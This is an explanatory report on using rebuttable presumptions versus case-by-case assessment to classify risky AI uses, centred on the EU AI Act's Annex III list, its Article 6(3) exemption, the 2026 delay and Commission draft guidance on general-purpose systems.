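# Rebuttable presumptions and case-by-case assessment as ways to classify risky uses of general-purpose AI models

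## Presumptions, individual assessments and models with many uses

Rebuttable presumptions and case-by-case assessments are two ways to decide which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) should carry extra legal duties. Governments that regulate AI usually reserve heavier duties, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for uses that could do serious harm. Lawmakers can list in advance the uses that count as risky unless someone shows otherwise, or they can write general criteria and leave an official or a company to judge each use against them.

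The sorting gets harder when one piece of software has many uses. A large language model, for example, is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text in reply to instructions. A hospital might use the same model to draft letters, rank job applicants and summarise medical notes. A clumsy letter does little harm, since whoever signs it will usually read it first. A bad ranking can lose a qualified applicant the job, and the applicant may never find out why. The medical summary is harder to classify. If it omits a drug allergy and the doctor relies on it, the patient could die, but if the doctor reads the full notes anyway, the omission may not matter. The software is the same in all these cases, and most of the difference in risk comes from the task and the setting.

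A *model* is the component that turns an input into an output. An *AI system* is the product people use, made of one or more models plus an interface, instructions and other software. A *use case* is a specific task in a specific setting, such as ranking applicants for nursing posts at one hospital. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The European Union's AI Act calls the party that places an AI system on the market its *provider* and the party that uses the system in its work the *deployer*. The *intended purpose* is the use a maker declares for a product in its instructions, marketing, contracts and technical documents.

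A *rebuttable presumption* is a rule that treats something as true, here that a use is risky, until the responsible party shows otherwise. Showing that the presumption does not hold in a particular case is called *rebuttal*. A *case-by-case assessment* judges each use on its own facts against general criteria, with no starting assumption. Laws often mix these methods. The AI Act lists high-risk uses but allows an exemption, US federal agencies work from a list of their own uses that they presume to be "high-impact", and Canada's government scores each of its systems separately.

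### The parts of a presumption

Presumptions are much older than AI regulation. Criminal courts presume that the accused is innocent. Many legal systems let a court presume that a person who has been missing for years is dead, so that the heirs can settle the estate. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit worked out a common structure for such rules in her 1983 article *On Presumption*, which Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, set out as a short inference:

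1. Pres(P, Q): if P holds, presume Q.
2. P holds.
3. Therefore, presumably, Q.

In Ullmann-Margalit's formula, P is the presumption-raising fact, or trigger, and Q is the presumed fact. For a hiring tool, P could be "this system ranks job applicants" and Q "this use is risky". Presuming that the use is risky is weaker than finding that it is, because her presumption rules concern how to proceed when the facts are in doubt, and Q may turn out to be false. Her formula doesn't include that possibility, although her explanation of the rule has a rebuttal clause. A 2006 conference paper, *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality*, includes the possibility that the presumed fact is false in its definition, under which people shall, in certain conditions, take something as true "unless there is stringent evidence to believe the contrary".

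A legislator using this structure must make several choices, including what triggers the presumption. The trigger should be easy to observe before anyone knows whether the use is dangerous. "Ranks job applicants" is a good trigger by this standard, while "could seriously affect someone's life" is a poor one, because applying it requires most of the assessment that the presumption was meant to avoid.

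The legislator must also specify what is presumed once the trigger is met, because that is what a rebuttal has to disprove. If the presumption is that the use could do significant harm, a company can respond with evidence that harm is unlikely. If the presumption is that the use belongs to a legal class, evidence about harm may be irrelevant, and the company can only argue that the use does not meet the trigger or that the statute contains an exception.

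A statute can give the right to rebut the presumption to the model's maker, the firm that built the hiring product or the employer that bought it, each of which knows different things about the use. It can also let outsiders, such as a trade union, contest a rebuttal afterwards.

Theorists disagree about how much proof a rebuttal needs. On Douglas Walton's earlier account, which Godden and Walton review, a presumption can be rebutted by showing that the circumstances of the case are exceptional or by new evidence that the presumption is false. Godden and Walton object that requiring proof of falsity is too demanding when people adopted the presumption only on practical grounds. They conclude that the standard should normally fall short of conclusive disproof and depend on the reasons behind the presumption. US federal civil courts use a light standard. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules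 of Evidence, the party facing a presumption has to produce some evidence against it, but the burden of finally persuading the court stays where it was. For the hiring tool, the employer's signed statement that recruiters read every application might be enough under a light standard, while a strict one might require tests of the tool's error rates on that employer's own applicants.

Someone also has to check the rebuttals. A regulator can approve each one before the company acts on it, inspect a sample later, or simply let the company keep its reasoning on file. The logician Alfred Sidgwick argued in 1884 that, outside institutions with authority, nobody is penalised for putting the burden of proof in the wrong place, and that to lay the burden on another person is merely to "request it as a favour". If no official ever reads the rebuttals, a statutory list comes close to merely asking companies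 to accept the burden.

If nobody acts, a presumption stands and the duties apply. Under a pure case-by-case method, a use that nobody has assessed has no legal class, and the company will probably carry on without meeting the duties. This may well be the biggest practical difference between the two methods, because many companies do nothing until someone makes them.

Lists come in several kinds. With a *closed list*, officials treat every listed use as risky and accept no evidence to the contrary. Lawyers sometimes call this a conclusive or irrebuttable presumption, although it works like an ordinary rule about what belongs in the class. A *rebuttable list* puts listed uses in the class until someone shows that a particular one does not belong there. A list that *only triggers an assessment* requires someone to examine the listed uses but does not determine the result. If the maker of the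 hiring tool has strong evidence that it is harmless, the tool stays in the risky class under a closed list but leaves it under a rebuttable one. If nobody has evidence either way, both of those lists put the tool in the risky class, while a list that only triggers an assessment leaves it unclassified until the assessment is finished.

Unlisted uses also get a default. Richard Whately, whose *Elements of Rhetoric* is the usual starting point for modern theories of presumption, argued that every restriction is an evil in itself, so anyone who defends one must prove it necessary. Most list-based AI laws apply roughly this presumption to unlisted uses.

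### When it pays to decide in advance

Legal scholars describe the choice between deciding early and deciding late as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards.

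The timing of classification affects who bears its cost. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply. Lawmakers write a rule once, but the cost of interpretation recurs with every application. If a rule costs *R* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds *R*/*s*. Thousands of employers use software to rank applicants, so it makes sense to settle the status of that practice once. A museum that uses a language model to decide which donated letters to keep may be the only one in the country doing so, and legislators are unlikely to write a rule for it.

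Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. An employer that sees "ranking job applicants" on a list knows its legal position before it buys the software, but one that faces a test of "significant risk" has to hire a lawyer or guess whether its use qualifies.

This theory does not fit AI assessments perfectly. In Kaplow's account, an adjudicator gives a standard its content after someone has acted, while many AI assessments take place after the law passes but before the system goes into use. Companies therefore learn their position earlier than a driver who argues with a judge about whether their speed was reasonable. But the cost argument still applies, because the company or the regulator pays for a new judgement each time.

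Lists of risky uses often include harmless ones, and some of these are there because the wording is coarse, not because the law uses a list. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A list can be crude ("AI in hiring") or fine ("AI that rejects applicants before a person has read the application"), and a case-by-case test can be as crude as a single yes-or-no question. Finer wording would exclude some of the harmless uses from a list, but it would also make the text longer and harder to write and read.

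A rebuttable presumption lets the legislator set a default classification in advance and leaves exceptions to be decided later, on the facts of each case. A company whose hiring tool is plainly risky can start meeting its duties without arguing over the classification, and only companies that think their tool is an exception have to spend money proving it.

### Which mistake to prefer

Kaplow's costs help to explain why a lawmaker might want a default, but not why the default should be "risky" rather than "harmless". Ullmann-Margalit's article addresses that gap. In her account, as Godden and Walton describe it, presumptions serve people who must settle a question when they have conflicting information or too little for a rational judgement. The need for an answer doesn't determine which answer to presume, so a rule that favours one in advance needs a separate justification, which can be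 epistemic, moral or procedural.

The presumption of innocence has a moral basis. *Putting the 'presumption' back in the 'presumption of innocence'* describes it as a practical presumption meant to avoid the greater harm, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The same reasoning applies to AI, but in the opposite direction. A legislator could mistakenly impose duties on a harmless tool, which wastes money and delays something useful, or leave a harmful tool without safeguards. A legislator who thinks the second mistake is much worse will presume risk.

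A legislator can sensibly presume that a kind of use is risky even when most such uses are harmless. Let *D* be the loss from imposing needless duties on a harmless use, *H* the loss from leaving a risky use without duties, and *p* the probability that the use is risky. Presuming risk gives the smaller expected loss when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means when *p* is larger than *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *D*, the threshold is one in ten, so the presumption is justified even for a kind of use that is harmless almost nine times out of ten. Whately made the same point when he denied that a presumption means "a preponderance of probability" in its favour. Evidence that most listed uses are harmless therefore shows that the list imposes many needless duties, but it is not enough to show that the list is wrong.

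There is still good reason to be wary of this argument, because anyone can justify almost any presumption by choosing a large enough *H*, and for new kinds of software *H* is usually a guess. Godden and Walton observe that whoever gets to presume something in an argument has the benefits of asserting it but only the burden of assuming it, so a shrewd arguer would presume as much as possible. Regulators face a similar temptation, because they can add an entry to a list with little effort and leave companies to rebut it. Researchers also cannot treat a legal presumption as evidence about the world. Ullmann-Margalit's rules bind only people who must act on an answer, so everyone else can suspend judgement on whether hiring tools do harm.

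### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers for illustration, 100 out of 1,000 uses of AI are risky.

Under the case-by-case method, officials assess every use at a cost of 10 units each, for a total of 10,000 units. They miss 10 of the 100 risky uses.

Under the rebuttable list, officials first check whether each use is listed, which takes 1 unit per use, or 1,000 units in total. The list covers 280 uses, 90 of them risky, and misses 10 other risky uses. Companies then file 220 rebuttals at 5 units each, for 1,100 units. In this example, the rebuttals cover all 190 harmless listed uses and 30 of the risky ones. Reviewers correctly release the 190 harmless uses but also mistakenly release 15 of the 30 risky ones.

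| | Assess every use | Rebuttable list |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sorting | 10,000 | 1,000 + 1,100 = 2,100 |
| Risky uses missed | 10 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Total cost if each missed use costs 100 | 11,000 | 4,600 |
| Total cost if each missed use costs 1,000 | 20,000 | 27,100 |

The list saves 7,900 units but misses 15 more risky uses, so it is the better method only if a missed use costs less than 7,900 ÷ 15, or about 527 units. Below that threshold, the list is better even though only about a third of the listed uses are risky.

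The result is sensitive to how well reviewers check rebuttals. Suppose they spend 10 units on each rebuttal instead of 5, and wrongly release 5 risky uses instead of 15. Sorting then costs 3,200 units, the list misses only 5 more uses than full assessment does, and the break-even point rises to 1,360 units per missed use. Spending more on checking rebuttals can improve a list more than any change to its wording.

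The example also favors the list in one respect, because it assumes that every company with a harmless use files a rebuttal. Some would not, since a small firm may never hear of the procedure or may fear a penalty if it gets the filing wrong. If 90 of the 190 don't file, they save 450 units in filings but take on unnecessary duties that cost 50 units each, or 4,500 in total. The list then costs 6,150 units in all, and the break-even point falls to about 257. Including the cost of drafting the list, which the example leaves out, would lower it further.

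### Why general-purpose models strain both methods

All of this arithmetic depends on someone being able to list the 1,000 uses. That is a fair assumption for a product that does one thing. The maker of a program that marks school exams declares that purpose, sells the program for it, and can check whether exam marking is on the list. But the maker of a general-purpose model might truthfully declare that the model answers questions and writes text. That description matches no entry on a list of risky uses, even though the model could perform half of them.

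The uses also change after the sale. A firm may buy an assistant in January to help its staff with letters. By June, someone in the personnel department is pasting in CVs and asking which five people to interview. The firm has bought nothing new and the maker has changed nothing, so the firm may not realise that it is now using the assistant as a hiring tool. A January assessment of the letter writing would not help it judge the risks of this new use.

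The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot find out how people use it. The developer's contracts may bar it from reading customers' text. If it publishes the model for anyone to download and run, it may not even know who the users are.

It is hard to choose what should trigger a presumption for a general-purpose model. If the trigger is what the model *can* do, every capable general-purpose model counts as both a hiring tool and a medical tool, and the list no longer distinguishes between them. If the trigger is the purpose the maker declares, a maker can avoid the presumption by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms of use, whatever its customers actually do. A trigger based on actual use is the most accurate, but the deployer is then the one who has the facts. An employer knows that it ranks applicants with the model, but may know almost nothing about how the model was built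 or where it tends to fail, which is the evidence that a rebuttal might need. Evidence about one use may also be of little help with another, since proof that a model summarises medical notes reliably is little evidence that it ranks applicants fairly.

The main problem with case-by-case assessment is volume. If a quarter of the 1,000 uses in the example change every year, assessing those 250 afresh takes 2,500 units a year, compared with about 525 to screen them against the list and handle their share of the rebuttals. Frequent change therefore favours the list, as long as the new uses resemble the old ones. If a risky use emerges that legislators did not foresee, the list does not cover it until someone amends the law, whereas a general criterion covers it immediately, provided that someone notices the use and applies the criterion.

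Hidden uses are a worse problem, because neither a longer list nor a more careful assessment would find them. Suppose that officials never learn of 200 of the 1,000 uses, and that 20 of these are risky, the same proportion as in the whole. Full assessment now misses 28 risky uses instead of 10, and the list misses 40 instead of 25. Both methods cost a fifth less because there are fewer uses to sort, and the break-even point stays at about 527 units. Someone who can see the hidden uses has to report them. With a general-purpose model that is usually the deployer, who may not realise that there is anything to report.

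## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and its exemption

The EU AI Act requires the provider to classify its system before the first customer uses it, by comparing the system's intended purpose with the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. A system whose purpose matches an entry is high-risk unless the provider concludes that the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The provider makes this judgment itself and needs no one's approval to act on it.

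High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use these systems have duties too. None of these duties apply if the system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), so providers have a strong financial incentive to argue that it does.

No company has had to make that argument in earnest yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the wording of the list or the exemption. Without cases, the best guide to both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after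 the deadline in the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Article 80 requires national authorities to use them when checking a provider's claim, so a company that ignores them risks having its claim rejected.

According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the consultation on the draft was extended to 23 July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of the final version in early December, so the details may still change.

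### Finding the use on the list

Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that city offices use to handle housing benefit applications, for example, may fall under essential public services.

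The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so it covers only the specific uses under each heading, not every system used in these areas. The Commission's standard examples include scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit.

Whether a use is on the list can depend more on the wording of an entry than on how much harm the use could do. The list covers software that rates a person's credit but not software that rates a company's credit, even if the bank also looks at the owner who backs the loan. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not covered, but one that also checks the face against a criminal database is. An accounting firm that screens clients for money laundering falls outside the law enforcement area because it is meeting its own legal duty and not working for the police, although a false alarm could hurt the client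 either way.

The housing benefit company can more easily tell whether its tool is on the list. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, which includes tools that help with those evaluations.

The company classifies a product by the purpose it has declared for that product. How a customer later uses it does not normally change the classification, although a separate rule covers systems sold for many purposes.

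The company may argue that a caseworker makes every final decision. The Commission rejects that argument in its draft. A human at the end of the process does not change the software's purpose, and human oversight is already a duty for high-risk systems. An employer's signed statement that recruiters read every application might rebut a presumption under a light standard, but it would not take a provider's system out of the high-risk class here. The caseworker's role still matters because it helps to show which tasks are left to the software, and the four conditions all concern tasks.

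### The four conditions

The exemption assumes that a system poses no significant risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) turns this into four conditions, of which a system needs to meet only one. The European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rejects a separate test of how risky the system is. A system that meets a condition counts as not posing a significant risk, even though some risk may remain, and excellent test results cannot exempt a system that meets none.

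The text leaves a little room for doubt about that last point, because it applies the exemption "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled" rather than "only where". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes the conditions as indicating the absence of significant risk and notes that the Act defines no general criteria. On that looser reading, a provider might try to claim the exemption by arguing directly that its system poses low risk. The Commission's reading is easier to apply, and market surveillance authorities will probably start from it.

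The housing benefit software could perform **a narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents into folders for leases, payslips and identity papers. The Commission gives a similar example from visa offices, where a tool scans documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The tool may also flag incomplete forms so the office can return them. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by merit, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or comments on the applicant's credibility.

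The exemption can cover software that improves finished human work, such as a tool that makes a caseworker's decision letter clearer. The human activity must be complete and have produced a result, and the software must refine that result without replacing it. The Commission stresses that the lawmakers wrote "improve" and not "review". Its draft accepts tools that flag errors in finished work but rules out improvements that change anyone's rights or economic position. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption covers software that flags a mistake in a rent calculation, because the tenant's payment changes when the caseworker corrects it.

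**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The explanatory text at the front of the Act mentions a tool that spots oddities in how a teacher has graded. For benefits, the Commission accepts a tool that looks for deviations in completed eligibility checks, as long as it proposes nothing on live cases and does not evaluate the staff. This condition gives the software a larger role than the other exemption conditions do, since its findings can lead someone to reopen a decision. The human review therefore has to be thorough and return to the original evidence. The software may point out that a refusal looks unusual, but it may not derive its own criteria from old cases and propose a new result.

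The exemption covers software that prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or linking files. The Commission's example is a tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance. It qualifies because it does not analyse the applicant's case. A tool that recommends refusing the application would not qualify, no matter how many people read the recommendation.

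Search tools are harder to classify than the draft suggests. The Act's explanatory text lists searching as preparatory work, but almost every search tool ranks its results, and the Commission treats ranking as a reason to deny that a task is narrowly procedural. If a caseworker with a 300-page file reads only the top ten hits, the ranking may decide the case. A provider and an authority could reasonably disagree about whether such a tool meets the preparatory condition.

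### Profiling and linked systems

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. If the housing benefit software estimates how likely a claimant is to have undeclared income, it is profiling and cannot be exempt. Simply grouping claimants by age need not count as profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement about them.

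The profiling rule can keep a system high-risk for reasons that have little to do with the people the list protects. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that looks for deviations in a firm's recruitment decisions could meet the exemption's condition on past patterns, but it stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. By contrast, a customs tool that assesses the risk of a shipment from its container number and route does not profile anyone.

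An Annex III system that profiles people is therefore always classed as high-risk. Many Annex III entries concern judgements about individual people, so this rule probably keeps most of the worrying systems in the class, whatever their providers claim about the exemption's conditions. It also makes the exemption less useful to a provider whose product is harmless but scores people in some minor way.

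A provider could also try to avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its product into modules. The housing benefit company could sell separate modules to sort documents, extract income figures, compare them with the legal limit and draft the decision. Some of these might meet a condition for exemption if they stood alone. However, the Commission treats linked systems as one system when their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to "agentic" systems, which carry out chains of linked actions. A module keeps its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into such a decision.

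This seems necessary, since otherwise any competent engineer could design around the list. But it creates a problem when the modules come from different firms, because the maker of the document sorter may not know what its customers connect to it. The Act addresses part of the problem by transferring the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

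### The paperwork and the challenge

A provider that wants the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. The European Commission expects the provider to state the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider keeps the document and gives it to national authorities on request.

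The provider must also register itself and the system in a public EU database under Article 49(2). Regulation 2026/1744 kept that duty but deleted two items from the form. The original version, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also required a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and the names of the EU countries where the system was available. The items left in Annex VIII are mostly contact details, the product's name, intended purpose and market status, and the condition that the provider relies on.

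A tenants' association that looks up the housing benefit software will therefore find the words "preparatory task" but not the company's reasons for thinking they apply. The lawmakers still call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the regulation's preamble. Cutting the summary saved providers very little work, because they have to write the full assessment anyway.

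Outsiders learn even less about systems used in policing and migration, because registrations in those areas go into a section of the database that only the Commission and national authorities can see. Article 49(4) also does not require the provider to state which condition for the exemption it relies on. It still refers to the deleted item about EU countries, which looks like an oversight.

Nobody has to approve the claim before the product goes on sale. A *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that checks products on the market, may challenge it later under Article 80 if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system is high-risk. The authority evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the provider was wrong, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance, and it can set a deadline. If the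 system is in use in other countries, the authority informs them and the Commission, and the provider has to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.

Under Article 80, a provider faces fines if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and fixes it in time pays no fine under this article. This is fair to small firms struggling with vague wording, but it also gives an unsure provider a reason to claim the exemption and wait. The cost of rebuilding a product already in use across Europe might deter such a provider.

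The 2026 regulation also put the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, in charge of some systems. The office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model or by another company in the same group, with exceptions including critical infrastructure and the courts. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems is wrongly classified, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has four months to say whether it will act.

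### How far it is a presumption

Article 6(3) begins "By derogation from paragraph 2", meaning as an exception to that paragraph's rule. The Act does not use the word "presumption" for the high-risk classification, although it does elsewhere, for instance for products that follow official technical standards.

In practice, the two articles fit much of Ullmann-Margalit's formula. An intended purpose listed in Annex III triggers the presumption that the system is high-risk. That conclusion stands, and the duties apply, unless the provider makes the case for a different result. Gasiola and colleagues similarly describe listed systems as "initially considered high risk" until providers declassify them.

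The exemption is less like a rebuttable presumption in what the provider has to prove. Someone rebutting a presumption of risk would bring evidence about risk, such as error rates or a record of safe use. Under the Commission's draft, the provider instead has to show that its software does a certain kind of task. A document sorter therefore qualifies without any evidence that it sorts well, and good evidence of safety doesn't help a provider whose software scores applicants.

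A bigger difference is that the provider decides whether its own rebuttal succeeds, whereas someone rebutting a presumption in court has to convince the court. A listed system is presumed high-risk if its provider makes no claim to the exemption. Once the provider has documented and registered a claim, the system is in practice presumed not to be high-risk until an authority finds sufficient reason to evaluate it and concludes otherwise.

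In the earlier example, which used invented figures, reviewers caught half of the 30 bad rebuttals, and the break-even point was about 527 units per missed use. If nobody reviews the rebuttals, all 30 get through, and the list misses 40 risky uses instead of 25. With the same sorting costs, the break-even point falls to 7,900 ÷ 30, or about 263 units. National authorities can make up the difference by catching half of the bad claims, but only if they look for them. EU lawmakers gave the late creation of those authorities as one reason for delaying the whole regime.

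### The delay to December 2027

The other main reason was the lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the high-risk requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The law firm William Fry pointed out that the long-awaited guidelines appeared in the same week that the EU moved the deadlines.

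The delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Article 6 and the high-risk duties. It does not cover Articles 49 and 80, so the rules on registering and challenging an exemption have formally applied since 2 August 2026. These rules have little effect on their own, because the high-risk classification does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

A high-risk system that was on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in the 2026 regulation that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sold one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same product for years. Systems for public authorities, which would include the housing benefit software, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a bank's credit-scoring tool has no final date. Software changes often, so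 how long a product stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

For some years, the number of exemption claims will be a poor measure of how many systems fall under the list, because some providers will have had no need to claim an exemption.

### How many systems the list catches

The Commission meant the high-risk class to be small. In the impact assessment accompanying its first proposal in April 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk.

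Most early outside counts were higher. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes AI in business, classified 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as personnel, accounting and customer service. It rated 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

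Hauer, Krafft, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, had computer scientists and lawyers classify AI products and projects from a public German database under the 2021 draft of the Act. They found that the Act would regulate about 30 per cent of them in some way, but warned that the database was not representative. In a survey of just over a hundred European AI start-ups at the end of 2022, about a third expected their own systems to be high-risk. Founders are not neutral judges of this, and some may have answered with the lobbying at the time in mind.

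These numbers are a poor guide to the share of AI systems that are high-risk under the current law. They all date from before the EU's institutions agreed the final text of the four conditions in December 2023, and none comes from a random sample of AI systems, which would be hard to draw because no register of them exists. The exemption should lower the share, while the Commission's narrow reading of the exemption and its treatment of linked systems tend to raise it.

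The most useful result here is that 40 per cent of cases were unclear, which suggests that trained people with time to spare often could not apply the draft list. This figure measures uncertainty but not disagreement. To measure disagreement, several people would have to classify the same systems separately, ideally using the final conditions and the Commission's examples. The result would show how much a system's class depends on who classifies it, which matters a good deal in a scheme where the provider does so alone.

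Newer work gives reasons to expect disagreement but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Gasiola and colleagues examine the Act's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and find that each part allows several interpretations that can lead to different results. The Commission has never published a method for calculating risk. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which providers choose the interpretation, or adjust whatever features are easy to measure, so that their system falls below the high-risk threshold. If the Commission's reading of Article 6(3) prevails, providers will have less opportunity to manipulate the risk calculation, since the exemption won't involve one. They may instead misdescribe the task, for example by calling a ranking tool a search tool.

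Better data should be available after December 2027. The EU database will include most of the listed systems that providers accept as high-risk, as well as those they declare exempt, so in most areas anyone will be able to calculate how often providers claim the exemption. This won't be possible for policing and migration, where the entries are not public, or for critical infrastructure, where providers register high-risk systems at national level. The database won't include unlisted systems, so it can't be used to calculate what share of all AI is high-risk.

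Even a reliable share would not show whether the list is too long, because a lawmaker can have good reason to list a kind of use that is mostly harmless. Judging the list would require knowing how many listed systems cause harm and how severe that harm is.

### Risks that are not on the list

Critics also object that the list classifies systems by kind of use instead of assessing each one. Gasiola and colleagues trace the Act's classification to an *abstract* risk assessment, in which lawmakers decided in advance which kinds of use are dangerous. A system therefore counts as minimal risk if it falls outside the Act's other categories, however much damage a particular version does. Its provider may follow a voluntary code of conduct or do nothing.

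In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, EU lawmakers write that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can restrict people's rights or shut some groups out of public services. They give this as an example of bias outside the high-risk class, to explain why providers of other systems should also be able to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. So a city's system for scoring housing benefit applicants is high-risk, while a system for scoring applicants for a market trader's permit may not be, even though someone's whole livelihood could depend on the permit.

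Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III by *delegated act*. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission has to review the list every year, and it can also remove uses or adjust the four conditions of the exemption. The rules for adjusting the conditions favour caution, because the Commission *may* add or change a condition if there is reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless, but *must* delete one if the evidence shows that this is needed to protect people.

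This is a decent answer for new uses within the eight areas. If benefits offices start to use AI in a way the present wording does not cover, the Commission could add that use without a new law. But Article 7 does not allow it to create a ninth area, so adding a harmful use in, say, leisure or private housing would require the Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. The Commission also has to show that a new use is at least as risky as those already on the list, and it has no agreed method for comparing them.

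New legislation can be fairly quick when the harm is plain. The 2026 regulation added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over two years after the original Act entered into force. Those apps had caused a public scandal, and victims could see what had been done to them. Harm can be harder to notice in other cases, such as when an applicant loses a permit because of a badly built scoring tool and never learns that the tool existed.

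The Commission will have trouble finding such cases itself. It can look up exempt systems in the database, but the shortened form no longer includes providers' reasons for thinking their systems qualify. Providers give the full assessment to national authorities on request, and the Commission can demand it only for systems that its AI Office supervises. Providers of unlisted systems don't have to file anything, so evidence for adding a use to the list has to come from complaints, journalists and researchers.

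## General-purpose systems under the EU list

The housing benefit company sold its software for one job, so it could look that job up in Annex III. A general chatbot is what the EU AI Act calls a *general-purpose AI system*, which runs on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, either directly or inside another product. Annex III lists uses, so a chatbot's classification depends on which of its possible uses count as its purpose.

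### What counts as the intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use, as set out in the provider's instructions, advertising and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore chooses the purpose through everything it publishes. The definition names advertising but not terms of service, where companies usually put their prohibitions, although the terms may count as statements.

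Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as a use that departs from the intended purpose but that one could expect from human behaviour or interaction between systems. The maker of a spelling checker can foresee that some employer will run application letters through it and reject the applicants with the most errors. If the maker's documents describe only proofreading, this is misuse, and it does not turn the spelling checker into a hiring tool. The provider's risk management must cover foreseeable misuse, but only once the system is already high-risk. Whether a use counts as intended or as misuse can therefore determine whether the provider has any high-risk duties.

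It is hard to distinguish intended use from misuse for a chatbot. An offer of help with "any task" seems to include ranking job applicants, so an employer who uses the chatbot for this may be misusing it or using it as advertised. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the legal question as unsettled. A provider's own description might be enough to keep its system out of the high-risk class, or authorities might look beyond it to how people actually use the system.

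### The presumption in paragraph 12

In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission determines a system's intended purpose by considering the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation together. If these describe a product as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include such uses, and the system counts as high-risk. The Commission expects this especially where the system is capable of such uses and they are reasonably foreseeable.

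A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses of a general-purpose system with just one line in the terms of service. The exclusion fails if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" invites those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

The law firm commentary DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) concludes that the paragraph "effectively creates a presumption" about broadly marketed systems, although the Commission does not use that word here. In Ullmann-Margalit's formula, presenting a system broadly triggers the presumption that the provider intends high-risk uses among others. The provider rebuts this presumption by showing that it has consistently excluded those uses.

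To decide whether a general-purpose system is high-risk, the Commission combines what the system can do with what its provider declares. It relies on the provider's declaration, but if the provider says nothing about high-risk uses, the Commission treats the provider as having accepted them.

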